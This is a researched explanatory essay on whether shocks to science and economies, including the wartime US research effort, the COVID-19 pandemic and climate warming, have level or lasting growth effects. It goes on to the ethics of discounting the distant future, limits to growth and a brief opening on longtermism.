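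The gain came from newcomers to the exiles' fields, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. Most of the newcomers had never held a patent in any of the 166 classes, which Moser and colleagues take as a sign that total invention increased. But some of them might otherwise have invented something outside chemistry, which the data can't show.

The dismissals therefore harmed chemistry in Germany much more than in the world as a whole. But only 26 of the 93 dismissed chemists ended up in American research, and no comparable study measures what happened to the rest.

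### The American war effort

Before the Second World War, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In 1940 it began hiring universities and companies to do war research, and from 1941 the new Office of Scientific Research and Development ran the programme. By 1945 the office had signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. It helped to develop radar, early computers and methods for mass-producing penicillin, and it funded early work on nuclear fission. At the peak, nearly one in eight US patents came from government-funded research, more than five times the share before the war or today.

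In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) compared clusters, each consisting of one type of technology in one county, by the share of their 1940s patents that the office had funded. Before the war, the clusters that later got the money were growing no faster than the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with no funding. Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed radar, had ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war.

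The gap was also still widening. Doubling a cluster's share of war-funded patents was associated with 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. This could be a growth effect or a slow climb to a higher level. Growth was about 1.2 percentage points a year higher up to 1960 and 0.8 points higher in the 1960s, so the extra growth may already have been fading.

The war contractors' own patents don't account for the increase, and neither do later government grants to the same places or patents that built directly on wartime inventions. Gross and Sampat conclude that the clusters became self-sustaining, as new firms started up there and others moved in to be near skilled workers and other laboratories.

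In medicine, the advantage from wartime funding faded. Gross and Sampat, in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, found that new research areas the programme had supported grew quickly afterwards, and they describe the long-run result as a "high-investment, high-growth development path". But according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*, the boost to the funded subjects shrank over the following decades, to about 60 percent for subjects that were new at the time and just under 20 percent for established ones. These effects are still large, but the shrinking gap suggests that the funded subjects were no longer growing faster than others.

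### More invention, or invention in a different place?

If a firm moves its laboratory from Ohio to Massachusetts, patents rise in Massachusetts without rising nationally. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that the same problem applies to their finding on jobs. Employment in the related industries was roughly 90 percent higher in 1980 in counties that had produced war-funded patents, but they can't tell how many of those extra jobs were new and how many came from other counties.

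Gross and Sampat compared patenting in the United States with patenting in Britain and France. In the technologies that the war office had funded most, American patenting rose over 50 percent more after the war than patenting in the other two countries. They take this as evidence of a large effect on American invention as a whole.

The comparison can't quite show that. The regression includes a separate term for the overall change in each country's patenting after the war, and that term would absorb any rise in total American invention. The estimate therefore measures only how much more the funded technologies pulled ahead of the unfunded ones in the United States than they did abroad. If an engineer gave up improving textile machines to work on radar and never went back, the estimate would rise and the total would stay the same. The comparison is strong evidence for another of the paper's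 conclusions, that the war turned American invention toward electronics and communications.

The programme also took the people working on radar and explosives away from the research they would have done in peacetime, which probably explains part of the slump in physics and engineering papers. Some of that research may only have been delayed, and some of the war research was useful in peacetime, so it is hard to establish even whether the net effect during the war years was positive or negative.

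There is little other evidence on the total. The long-run chart of US income per head shows no obvious upward bend after 1945. World scientific output has grown faster since 1952 than in the 70 years before, but more slowly than in the mid-nineteenth century, when hardly any government paid for research on this scale.

If the war raised total invention, it was most plausibly through what governments did when it ended. America's wartime research office closed, but the military, the new Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health took over many of its contracts, and Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950. At the height of the Cold War, the government's share of patents was a little over half its wartime peak but several times its 1930s level. In Jones's model, a lasting rise in the share of people doing research speeds up growth for decades and leaves knowledge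 on a permanently higher path. The war may well have brought that rise forward, but nobody knows how much of it would have come anyway as governments grew richer and science became more useful to them.

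## What did COVID-19 do to scientific research?

Scientists in the United States and Europe worked much shorter hours in the spring of 2020. By January 2021 their hours were nearly back to normal, but they had started fewer new projects. They submitted unusually many papers to journals early in the pandemic, but in most Western countries the number they published fell in 2022 and 2023. The missing projects may have left a small lasting gap in knowledge. Nothing so far shows that science now advances more slowly, although in some fields the fall in papers is steep enough to look like a slowdown. The pandemic also brought a scientific gain, as researchers developed vaccines in less than a year.

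### Hours and new projects

An idea often takes two or three years to become a paper, so papers published in 2020 mostly report work that began before the pandemic. The damage shows up sooner in researchers' working hours and in the number of new projects they start.

Myers, Tham and colleagues sent out the survey behind *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* on April 13, 2020. The 4,535 professors and laboratory heads who answered had cut their average working week from 61 hours to 54, and their research time by 24 percent. Chemists and biochemists, who need laboratories, lost 30 to 40 percent of their research time, while mathematicians, computer scientists and economists lost much less. Scientists with a child aged five or under reported a 17 percent larger drop in research time than otherwise similar colleagues.

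Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, repeated the survey in January 2021, bringing the total across both rounds to 6,982 respondents. By then the working week was only 2.2 hours shorter than before the pandemic. About a third of the scientists had done some COVID-19 research in 2020, and their output had hardly changed. The others reported 9 percent fewer publications than in 2019, 15 percent fewer journal submissions and 36 percent fewer new projects. They usually started three projects a year, so this was about one fewer per scientist. Among all respondents, the share who started no new projects rose from 9 to 27 percent.

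New projects fell by a similar amount in nearly every field, even though laboratory closures had hurt chemists far more than mathematicians. The cause was probably something that affected all scientists, such as exhaustion or fewer chance meetings with colleagues. Publication records offer some support for the second explanation. In a set of 9.5 million articles and preprints (papers that scientists post before a journal has reviewed them), the share of author pairs working together for the first time fell about 5 percent in 2020 among papers on subjects other than COVID-19.

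As a rough estimate, if a third of scientists started as many projects as usual and the rest started 36 percent fewer, the average decline was 24 percent. If discoveries fall in proportion, science lost about a quarter of a year's work. Knowledge that normally grows 2 percent a year would then be about half a percent below its old path, and growth theory suggests that half of such a gap closes in 23 to 69 years.

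The true loss could well be smaller, because scientists probably dropped their least promising ideas first and may have started some of the missing projects in 2021. But the calculation also ignores the work that some COVID-19 projects displaced. The disruption also lasted longer for some people. *Continued impact of COVID-19 pandemic on clinical and translational science early-career researchers* (Mayowski, Meagher and colleagues, 2022) found that 74 percent of the early-career medical researchers surveyed reported several kinds of harm to their research in both 2020 and 2021.

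The surveys are weak evidence about the size of the effect. Only 1.6 percent of the scientists whom Myers and colleagues contacted replied, and those strongly affected by the pandemic were probably the most likely to do so. Scientists may also disagree about what counts as a new project.

### A surge of papers

Scientists submitted more papers during the pandemic, even though they started fewer projects. *mBio*, a microbiology journal, received 1,440 submissions in the six months before the lockdowns of March 2020 and 1,777 in the six months after. Submissions still rose 12.8 percent when papers on COVID-19 were left out. Casadevall and Clark (2024), in *Estimating the productivity cost of administrative duties and work-related engagements*, point out that most laboratories were closed, so the extra papers could not have come from new experiments. They think that scientists, with no commute,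 no conference travel and fewer meetings, finally wrote up old results.

Casadevall and Clark infer that a typical microbiology laboratory has a backlog of unpublished work equal to 20 to 25 percent of its yearly output, but their figures imply a smaller one. Submissions rose 23 percent for six months, which is about 12 percent of a year's submissions, or 6 percent without the COVID-19 papers. Nearly a fifth of the remaining increase was short reviews and opinion pieces, which don't require a laboratory.

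Research on COVID-19 grew very quickly. In *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature*, Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues counted 718,660 COVID-19 publications by August 2024, with almost two million authors. COVID-19's share of all scientific publications peaked at 4.7 percent in September 2021, stayed above 4 percent for another year and fell to 1.9 percent by July 2024. COVID-19 papers made up 65 of the 100 most cited papers from 2020 but only 7 of the 100 most cited from 2023.

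### One jump and one slope

The most careful study of what followed the surge covers ecology and evolution, where researchers wrote little about the virus. For *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity*, Meirmans, Postma and colleagues (2025) persuaded 25 journals to share their normally private records of 233,289 submissions, most of them from early 2012 to mid-2023. These records show how much scientists wrote, not just how much editors accepted.

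The researchers fitted a model that separates an immediate jump from a change in slope. In simplified form, with N for the number of submissions a month and t for time in years, it is

ln N(t) = a + T·t + D·S(t) + P·(t − t0)·S(t)

Here t0 is March 2020, and S(t) is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. T is the old trend, D is the jump when the pandemic began, and P is the difference between the new slope and the old one. The old path is the old trend extended past March 2020. The model also allows for differences between journals and between months of the year.

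| | Estimate | Standard error | What it means for submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, the old trend | 0.017 | 0.002 | Up 1.7% a year before the pandemic |
| D, the jump | 0.104 | 0.017 | Up 11% at once in March 2020 |
| P, the change in slope | −0.129 | 0.008 | Down 12% a year relative to the old trend |
| T + P, the new slope | −0.112 | | Down 10.6% a year |

By these estimates, submissions had returned to their pre-pandemic trend after about ten months and were 25 percent below it after three years. That trend may be a slightly high baseline, because growth was already slowing before 2020. But even if submissions would otherwise not have grown at all after March 2020, the shortfall after three years would be 21 percent.

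In all 29 countries with enough data, submissions jumped and then grew more slowly than before or fell. The reversal was mild in China and among the steepest in Brazil, and American submissions also dropped sharply. Prestigious journals fared no differently from others. The share of papers that journals accepted rose only slightly at the start of the pandemic and then fell back, so journals did not make up for the shortage by lowering their standards. A different method, which chose the date of the break in submissions separately for each journal, found a break in 18 of the 25 journals, on average in April 2020.

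Missing fieldwork probably explains more of the drop in submissions than ecologists sending in early the papers they would otherwise have submitted in 2022. In a 2020 survey of American ecologists, nearly 80 percent reported obstacles to fieldwork, and one predicted "a huge gap in 2022 publications". Early submission explains only a small part of the drop. The estimates imply that the journals received extra submissions equal to about 4 percent of a normal year's total during the first ten months, then fell short by about 35 percent of a year's total between then and mid-2023.

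The change in slope, P, is by definition a change in a growth rate, but it is not necessarily a growth effect, which has to last. These journals have just over three years of data after the break. If submissions kept falling 10.6 percent a year, by 2040 the journals would receive about 12 percent of what they received in early 2020, which nobody expects. The model fits a straight line to whatever happened after March 2020, and several different histories produce the same line. Submissions could surge, drop to a lower plateau and then grow at their old rate, which would be a level effect. They could also surge, fall when the projects missing from 2020 would have produced papers, and recover once newer projects are finished, which would be a transitory effect.

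The small standard error doesn't show whether the decline is a growth effect, because it reflects how closely a line fits the months up to mid-2023, and all 25 journals went through the same pandemic. A more flexible version of the model found that the decline was, if anything, getting steeper, so submissions had not yet reached a floor. That is consistent with a growth effect, but also with a level effect that was still unfolding when the data ended.

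Meirmans and colleagues say that their analysis can't prove the pandemic caused the reversal. It also can't show how much ecology research scientists did in total, because most of the 25 journals belong to scientific societies, and some authors may have moved to the large open-access journals that were growing quickly in those years.

### Why did the number of papers fall after 2021?

The pattern extended beyond ecology. *The long shadow of COVID-19* (Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado, 2025) examined the publication output of fourteen of the most productive countries in three databases. Output peaked in 2021 and declined in 2022 and 2023 in most Western countries, Japan and Brazil, but not in China or India. World totals in the Web of Science fell from 3.06 million papers in 2021 to 2.98 million in 2022 and 2.77 million in 2023, according to *Drop in number of scientific articles published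 worldwide* (2025) in Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research funder's magazine.

Fading interest in the virus explains only part of this fall of more than 9 percent, because by July 2024 the COVID-19 share of publications had dropped less than 3 percentage points from its peak. Rousseau and colleagues also found the same decline when they excluded biomedicine.

Some of the fall was a return to trend after an unusual surge. Ahrabian, Rusti and colleagues (2024), in *Surprising Resilience of Science During a Global Pandemic*, followed 25 million publications from the 1,000 universities and institutes with the most publications. They fitted a straight line to each group's output from 2010 to 2019 and compared later output with it. In late 2020 the average institution published 12 to 14 percent more than the line implied, and by late 2022 it was within about 4 percent of the line. There were large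 differences between regions.

| Papers per institution, compared with the 2010–2019 trend (%) | Late 2020 | Late 2021 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | +14 | +14 | +11 |
| Europe | +11 | +7 | −4 |
| North America | +14 | +4 | −8 |
| Oceania | +7 | +4 | −12 |
| South America | +16 | +1 | −20 |

Outside Asia, output had fallen from above its old trend to below it by late 2022. The shortfall may be larger than it appears, because a straight-line trend underestimates something that grows by a percentage each year. If output had been growing 4 percent a year, a line fitted to 2010–2019 would be about 3 percent too low by 2022. But missing papers may also make the shortfall look too large, since Ahrabian and colleagues downloaded their data in September 2023, and databases often take longer than that to add all of a year's papers.

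The number of active researchers held up better than the number of papers. In late 2022 it was on average within about 1 percent of the pre-pandemic trend, and the number who had first published within the past five years was about 10 percent above trend. This matters because, in growth models, a lasting loss of researchers does far more long-run harm than a year of interrupted work.

Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) analysed 17 million papers from 2019 to 2022 for *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*. The slowdown they found seems much larger, but it is measured against 2019 alone, and one year is a poor guide to the earlier trend. The monthly number of journal articles on subjects other than COVID-19 rose by 7,260 each month during 2019 and by only 1,385 each month afterwards. The 2019 increase amounts to growth of about 29 percent a year, which science has never sustained.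 Their yearly totals look more ordinary.

| | Journal articles not about COVID-19 (millions) | Growth from the year before (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.64 | |
| 2020 | 3.90 | 7.2 |
| 2021 | 4.09 | 4.9 |
| 2022 | 4.10 | 0.3 |

Growth averaged 4.1 percent a year over the three years, about the same as the long-run growth rate of science, so the surge and the stall cancelled out, at least up to 2022.

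The steeper fall in the Web of Science in 2023 has another likely cause. In March of that year Clarivate, which runs the database, removed dozens of journals over concerns about quality, including one that had published about 17,000 papers in 2022. Publishers were also closing or shrinking journals that had accepted fake papers. Such clean-ups reduce the count without reducing the amount of real science, and they affect some countries more than others. The *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, reports that the agency's filters remove about 13 percent of India's articles from 2008 to 2023 and 7 percent of China's. That may help explain why Rousseau and colleagues found sustained growth in both countries while Pesquisa FAPESP found that both declined in 2023.

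Clean-ups can't explain the ecology results, because those journals counted their own submissions. Funding might explain some of them. World spending on research and development reached $3.48 trillion in 2024, according to NCSES's *Discovery*, so there was no general collapse in funding. But companies do most of that research and publish little of it, and universities were under more pressure. Meirmans and colleagues note that South American universities were hit hard, Britain and Australia diverted money away from theirs, and American universities lost many temporary researchers as well as fees from foreign students.

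These causes are hard to separate in Brazil, for example, where scientists published fewer articles in 2022 than in 2021, the first fall since 1996. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Databases show that the number of articles published by scientists in Brazil* reports a drop of 8 percent in the natural sciences and less than 1 percent in the social sciences. Closed laboratories would produce that difference, but so would a shortage of money, since experiments cost more than interviews. Brazil's federal research budget had been shrinking for years before the pandemic.

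The missing projects of 2020 best fit the timing of the fall in output, since their papers would have appeared mainly in 2022 and 2023. If they are the main cause, output should recover as later projects finish, and there are signs that it has. Bett Blog's *Brazilian scientific output returns to growth in 2024* (2025) reports that Brazil's output grew that year but was still below its pre-pandemic level. AAU, an association of North American research universities, cites a US government count of 3.5 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2024. The previous edition gave 3.3 million for 2022, but revisions between editions make the comparison rough. Counts for recent years need particular caution, and the OECD (2025) left 2024 out of its May 2025 figures because incomplete data would give "highly biased results".

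### Has AI hidden the end of the story?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just as the surge was fading. Tools that make papers easier to write can raise the number of papers even if scientists don't make more discoveries, so any recovery in paper counts since then is hard to interpret.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Output in computer science and physics grew faster after 2022, which they associate with AI tools, though they did not test the link directly. Computer science would probably have grown quickly anyway because so many people were moving into AI research. In the health and life sciences, output jumped in 2023, especially in Asia, but they attribute the jump to a pandemic slowdown in 2022. By 2024, Asian output was close to its pre-2022 trend. This is consistent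 with a temporary effect, at least among the open-access papers in their data.

Other changes since 2022 are harder to explain as a rebound. *Return of the solo author* (2026) examines the share of papers with a single author, which began to recover in 2022. If the share were only returning to normal after the large teams of the COVID-19 years, it should have recovered most in the fields where it dipped most in 2020. But chemistry had a deep dip and no recovery in 2022, while mathematics had no dip and one of the largest rises. In engineering, the upward change in 2022 was about twice the size of the earlier dip.

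In *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026) found that papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* have become longer since 2022, while authors from countries where English is not the main language work in smaller teams and with fewer native speakers. The researchers suggest that AI tools have partly replaced colleagues who used to help with the language. If so, counts of papers and co-authors no longer measure quite what they did in 2019, and the pre-pandemic publication trend becomes a less useful comparison each year.

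### Working with people farther away

The pandemic forced scientists to learn to work together over video, and many kept doing so. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.6 million preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. The share of collaborations between people at different institutions had been falling since 2015 but began to rise in 2021, and the average distance between co-authors also rose sharply. If the change lasts, scientists will be able to choose partners from a larger pool, a gain that a count of papers would miss.

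It isn't clear that the work is any better. First-year citations to preprints had risen for two decades, but they declined after 2020, even for papers on subjects other than COVID-19. Venturini and colleagues suspect that video calls are a poor substitute for the unplanned conversations that produce good ideas, which fits the fall in new projects in 2020. But citations began to decline before long-distance collaboration picked up, so that collaboration can't have started the decline. Citations also depend on how many later papers are published, and that number was falling in many countries.

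### Vaccines in eleven months

The clearest gain came from vaccines. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on December 2. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

Much of the time saved was waiting time. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally have run one after another. Governments ordered doses in advance, so companies could start production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus also spread so quickly that Pfizer's trial, with about 43,000 volunteers, took only a few months to record 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group.

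Most of the science behind the vaccine predated the pandemic. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case one from the surface of the virus. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to alter mRNA so that it did not provoke a harmful immune reaction. The pandemic added money, factories and proof from billions of doses that the method was safe enough for general use.

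COVID-19 vaccines had a large direct benefit, though estimates vary widely. Oliver Watson and co-authors at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and co-authors later estimated that they prevented about 2.5 million through 2024.

Later uses of mRNA vaccines matter more for long-run progress. In 2024, US regulators approved an mRNA vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus. In a trial of 157 people with melanoma, a skin cancer, those who received a personalized mRNA vaccine with a standard drug had a 44 percent lower risk of recurrence or death than those who received the drug alone. Both projects build on research from before 2020, but the pandemic probably sped them up.

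How long that lead lasts depends on whether it also brings later discoveries forward. Suppose the pandemic advanced mRNA medicine by five years. If every later discovery in the field also arrives five years early, the gain is a level effect. If the next steps depend on something else, such as a better understanding of tumours, the field eventually ends up where it would have been without the pandemic and the gain is transitory, though patients will have benefited in the meantime. The effort also displaced other research, since many of the two million authors who wrote about COVID-19 would otherwise have studied something else, as would the physicists who built wartime radar. Part of the lead may already be shrinking, since the US government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025.

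## How far apart do the two descriptions drift over centuries?

A shock that permanently lowers output by 5 percent and one that slows growth by 0.1 percentage points a year leave an economy about equally far below its old path after 50 years. After 1,000 years, the first shock still leaves output 5 percent below that path, while the second leaves it 63 percent below. How much this difference matters depends on how much weight the distant future gets, and on whether a slowdown, or growth itself, can last that long.

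### The gap over a thousand years

If growth falls by s a year, output after t years is e^(−st) times what it would have been, so the gap is

1 − e^(−st)

With s = 0.001, the gap passes 5 percent after about 51 years. The table shows the imaginary economy, which would otherwise have grown 2 percent a year, over a much longer period.

| Years after the shock | Gap from a one-off 5% loss (%) | Gap from growth 0.1 points slower (%) | Years the slower economy is behind |
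|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 300 | 5 | 26 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 63 | 50 |

If we add up all the output lost since the shock, the slowdown takes about 82 years, rather than 51, to cause the larger loss. Most people alive when the shock hits would therefore lose less from the slowdown.

The 63 percent figure assumes that for a thousand years nothing restores the old growth rate, neither new technology nor catching up with other countries. A slowdown that ended sooner would leave only a level effect.

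The same loss looks much smaller in the last column. After a thousand years the slower economy is only 50 years behind, and it is about 178 million times as rich as when it started. An increase that large is a reason to doubt that 2 percent growth can last a thousand years.

### How discounting changes the comparison

Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At a discount rate r, a dollar of output t years from now counts as e^(−rt) dollars today. If output grows at rate g, all future output on the old path is worth y0/(r − g). Slower growth reduces this to y0/(r − g + s), so the share lost is

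s/(r − g + s)

A permanent 5 percent loss always reduces the total by 5 percent, while the reduction from the slowdown depends on how far the discount rate exceeds the growth rate.

| Discount rate minus growth rate (points) | Cost of the one-off loss (%) | Cost of the slowdown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50 |

The one-off loss and the slowdown are equally bad when the difference is 1.9 points. Above that, the one-off loss is worse, even though the slowdown eventually leads to an almost total loss.

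Economists disagree about the rate because it combines two judgments. The standard formula, which goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928, is

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. The term ηg accounts for extra money being worth less to richer people, and η measures how quickly its value falls as they get richer. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used δ = 0.1 percent, η = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. At about the same time, William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his climate models, used δ = 1.5 percent and η = 2, which gives 5.5 percent with growth of 2 percent. The slowdown in the table would cost half the value of all future output on Stern's numbers and less than 3 percent on Nordhaus's.

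Nordhaus chose values that match the returns people demand on investments. Stern treated δ as an ethical question and thought the only good reason to discount future well-being was the small chance that nobody would be alive to enjoy it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Stubborn Attachments*, a book review on Overcoming Bias, points out that most people's actions suggest they care little about the distant future, and that such preferences are consistent. That is a fair description of behaviour, but it doesn't settle what a government owes to people who can't yet vote or trade.

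### Tyler Cowen's case for growth

Hanson was reviewing a book by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, who argues that sustained growth matters more than almost any one-off gain. Cowen's essay *The Case for the Longer Term*, based on the book, starts from the difficulty of judging policies that help some people and hurt others. He thinks comparing a much richer society with a poorer one is easy, because life in the richer one is better for nearly everyone. Over time, small differences in yearly growth compound into a gap that large. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living.

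The argument also depends on counting the distant future in full. Cowen accepts that firms should discount cash, but not that societies should discount well-being. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, he objects that a discount rate of 5 or 7 percent can make a nickel today worth more than saving the whole world some centuries from now. At 7 percent, a nickel today is worth about as much as $25 trillion in 500 years.

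Cowen would maximize only growth that can last, within limits set by human rights, and his measure of wealth includes leisure and the environment.

**Is more money worth less to the rich?** The sociologist Joshua Kim, replying to Cowen's essay, asks why anyone should sacrifice now for grandchildren who will be much richer anyway. His objection has force even if nobody discounts future well-being. If a 1 percent rise in income is worth half as much to someone twice as rich (η = 2), then at 2 percent growth the 5 percent loss and the 0.1-point slowdown do exactly the same total harm over all of time. The slowdown takes a larger share of income from later generations, but each percent matters less to them because they are richer. If a 1 percent rise is worth the same to everyone (η = 1), the harm from the slowdown grows without limit relative to the harm from the one-off loss.

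Rejecting pure time preference is therefore not enough to put growth first. Cowen partly concedes this when he says that someone who cares only about happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. His case is stronger for people who also value creativity, tolerance and discovery, and who think that richer societies keep producing more of them.

In Noahpinion's *Book Review* (2019), the economist Noah Smith argues that most so-called pro-growth policy has only a level effect. Cutting the top tax rate from 40 to 25 percent might raise output a little, but the gain is unlikely to compound over centuries. Romer's model is the exception, because in it a richer economy can fund more research and so grow faster permanently. Smith doubts that this explains much of history. In his view, Britain and the Netherlands did not start the Industrial Revolution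 simply because they were slightly richer and could fund more researchers. He adds that even now, nobody could confidently tell an official in fifteenth-century China how to industrialize the country.

The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find strengthens Smith's point. In semi-endogenous models, even a permanent increase in research has only a level effect, which takes many decades to appear. Cowen replies that economists know fairly well which policies damage growth, though they know much less about which ones raise it, and that good institutions are likely to help in many possible futures. But avoiding damage protects the growth a society already has, which is a more modest aim than speeding it up.

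Level effects can also be large. Cochrane (2015), a blog post by an economist, describes China's rise as a pure level effect because it came from removing barriers to efficiency rather than from new research. China's output per head rose from $955 in 2000 to $7,594 in 2014, in current dollars, so inflation and a stronger currency account for part of the increase. But even if real output per head only tripled, growth that was 0.1 percentage points faster would take about 1,100 years to match the gain. For a poor country, a large level effect raises income far more over the next several generations than any plausible growth effect would.

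Cowen considers the possibility that progress reverses to be the weakest point in his argument. If gains tend to wear off, as the rise in English wages after the Black Death did, neither a one-off gain nor faster growth lasts, and there is little reason to prefer one to the other.

A constant yearly chance of collapse works like an extra discount rate, since benefits after the collapse never arrive. Cowen told Wiblin that there was at least a 10 percent chance of a return to a much poorer world within a thousand years, or at least about 0.01 percent a year. In Patel's *The Great Reset*, a 2020 podcast interview, Cowen recalled a half-joking guess that civilization had another 700 or 800 years, which implies a risk of about 0.13 percent a year. If a 1 percent rise in income is always worth the same and nothing else reduces the value of the future, the risk would have to reach 1.9 percent a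 year before the one-off loss became as bad as the slowdown. At that rate, civilization would last only about 53 years on average. Anyone who expects it to last for centuries can't use the risk of collapse to dismiss growth effects.

A very long horizon causes Cowen a different problem. He told Patel that if successful growth could continue for long enough, people would stop caring much about its speed and care only about safety, because so much would be lost if it ended.

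### If growth has to end

All of these comparisons assume that growth can continue at a steady rate, but arithmetic suggests that it can't do so for very long. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) calculates that at 2 percent annual growth, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and no one could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

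The usual reply is that growth can mean better things rather than more things. A review of Cowen's book published by AIER, an American free-market research institute, calls economic progress unlimited for this reason. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that this is possible in principle but shows what it would take. He imagines a year in which every second is worth as much to one person as everything the world now produces in a year. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2 percent growth would reach that total value in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be worth about 20 billion times as much again. Ten thousand more years of 2 percent growth is therefore a strange assumption, though this doesn't prove that growth must end.

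Suppose instead that output can rise to a thousand times its present level and no further. An economy growing at 2 percent reaches this ceiling in 345 years, and one growing at 1.9 percent reaches it in 364. The gap between them grows to 29 percent, then closes within 18 years as the slower economy catches up. The growth effect is therefore transitory, although it takes nearly four centuries to pass.

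At a steady 2 percent growth rate, losing 5 percent of output is the same as running 2.6 years late. If growth slows as output nears a ceiling, the two are no longer the same, and what happens next depends on whether the shock removed a share of output or delayed growth.

If the shock only postponed discoveries and investment, the economy follows the same path as before, 2.6 years late. Once growth has slowed to 0.3 percent a year, the delay lowers output by only 0.8 percent, and once growth stops, it doesn't lower output at all. If the shock instead destroyed 5 percent of something the ceiling depends on, such as fertile land that nobody can restore, output stays 5 percent lower forever. That loss is equivalent to a 17-year delay when growth is 0.3 percent a year, and the economy never reaches the old ceiling.

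Over the first ten thousand years at the ceiling, the permanent loss adds up to 500 years of output. The total loss from the delay is about 2.6 years of output. Most historical shocks look more like delays, because people can still make a missed discovery or build a missing factory later.

Karnofsky thinks the present era of steady growth is more likely to end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion of growth, perhaps driven by advanced AI, than to continue for thousands of years. A slowdown of 0.1 points would do the most damage only if steady growth continued for centuries, which it would not do in any of those three futures.

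### Extending a few bad years

Mistaking a level effect for a growth effect can produce large errors over long periods. Suppose an economy loses 5 percent of its output in one year and then grows 2 percent a year as before. An analyst who looks back after five years finds that growth has averaged only about 1 percent a year. If the analyst extends that rate for a century, projected output ends up 64 percent below its old path, when the true gap will be 5 percent. More data reduces the error, but the projected gap is still 40 percent with ten years of data and 23 percent with twenty.

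Ordinary swings in growth cause the same problem even without a crisis. If the growth rates of US output per hour for 1995–2007 and 2007–2020 were each extended for a century, the resulting levels would differ by a factor of 3.2. In a discussion of the scientist Vaclav Smil's work on growth, the American journal The New Atlantis notes that a period of stagnation can be the top of one S-shaped curve or the bottom of the next, and nobody can tell which until it is over.

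Research on warming shows how much this can distort a forecast. Casey, Fried and Goode (2022), in *Projecting the Impact of Rising Temperatures*, estimate that warming under a high-emissions scenario would lower world output by 3.4 percent if it affects only the level of output. An influential earlier projection that assumed a growth effect put the loss at about 20 percent. The two cases are hard to tell apart in yearly output figures, because lower productivity slows growth for several years either way while the capital stock adjusts. Casey and colleagues therefore looked at total factor productivity, which should drop once and then grow normally if warming has only a level effect. Most of their evidence pointed to a level effect.

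When the projection allowed for both level and growth effects, its range became too wide to be useful. The central estimate was that warming would raise output by 14.9 percent, but the plausible range ran from a 56 percent loss to a 301 percent gain. The growth-effect models that Newell and colleagues tested gave similarly scattered results. A small error in an estimated growth rate compounds over time, just as a real slowdown does.

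A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake, treating the 1 percent gap left by ten years of slower growth as a level effect and so missing most of the 9.5 percent gap after a century. Because the gap from a slowdown keeps widening, even a small chance of one eventually matters. After about 700 years, a 10 percent chance of a 0.1-point slowdown reduces expected output by 5 percent. But a slowdown this small is too hard to detect in decades of data for forecasters to tell whether its probability is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. They have to estimate the probability from a theory of what drives growth and whether anything would correct the slowdown.

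## How does delaying progress compare with changing humanity's long-term path?

The loss from a shock that only delays progress is the same however long humanity lasts, while the loss from a shock that ends humanity or leaves it permanently worse off grows with the length of the future. If humanity could last a million years, a 1-in-400,000 chance of extinction does about as much expected harm as a certain delay of two or three years.

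Comparisons like this come mainly from writers on longtermism. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism in *Essays on Longtermism* as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists consider how today's choices affect the world over thousands or even millions of years, and most of them think a benefit counts just as much if it comes later.

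### Why Bostrom ranks safety above speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could allow a vast number of people to live happy lives across the part of the universe humans can reach. Even a short delay in developing it would therefore prevent an extremely large number of those lives.

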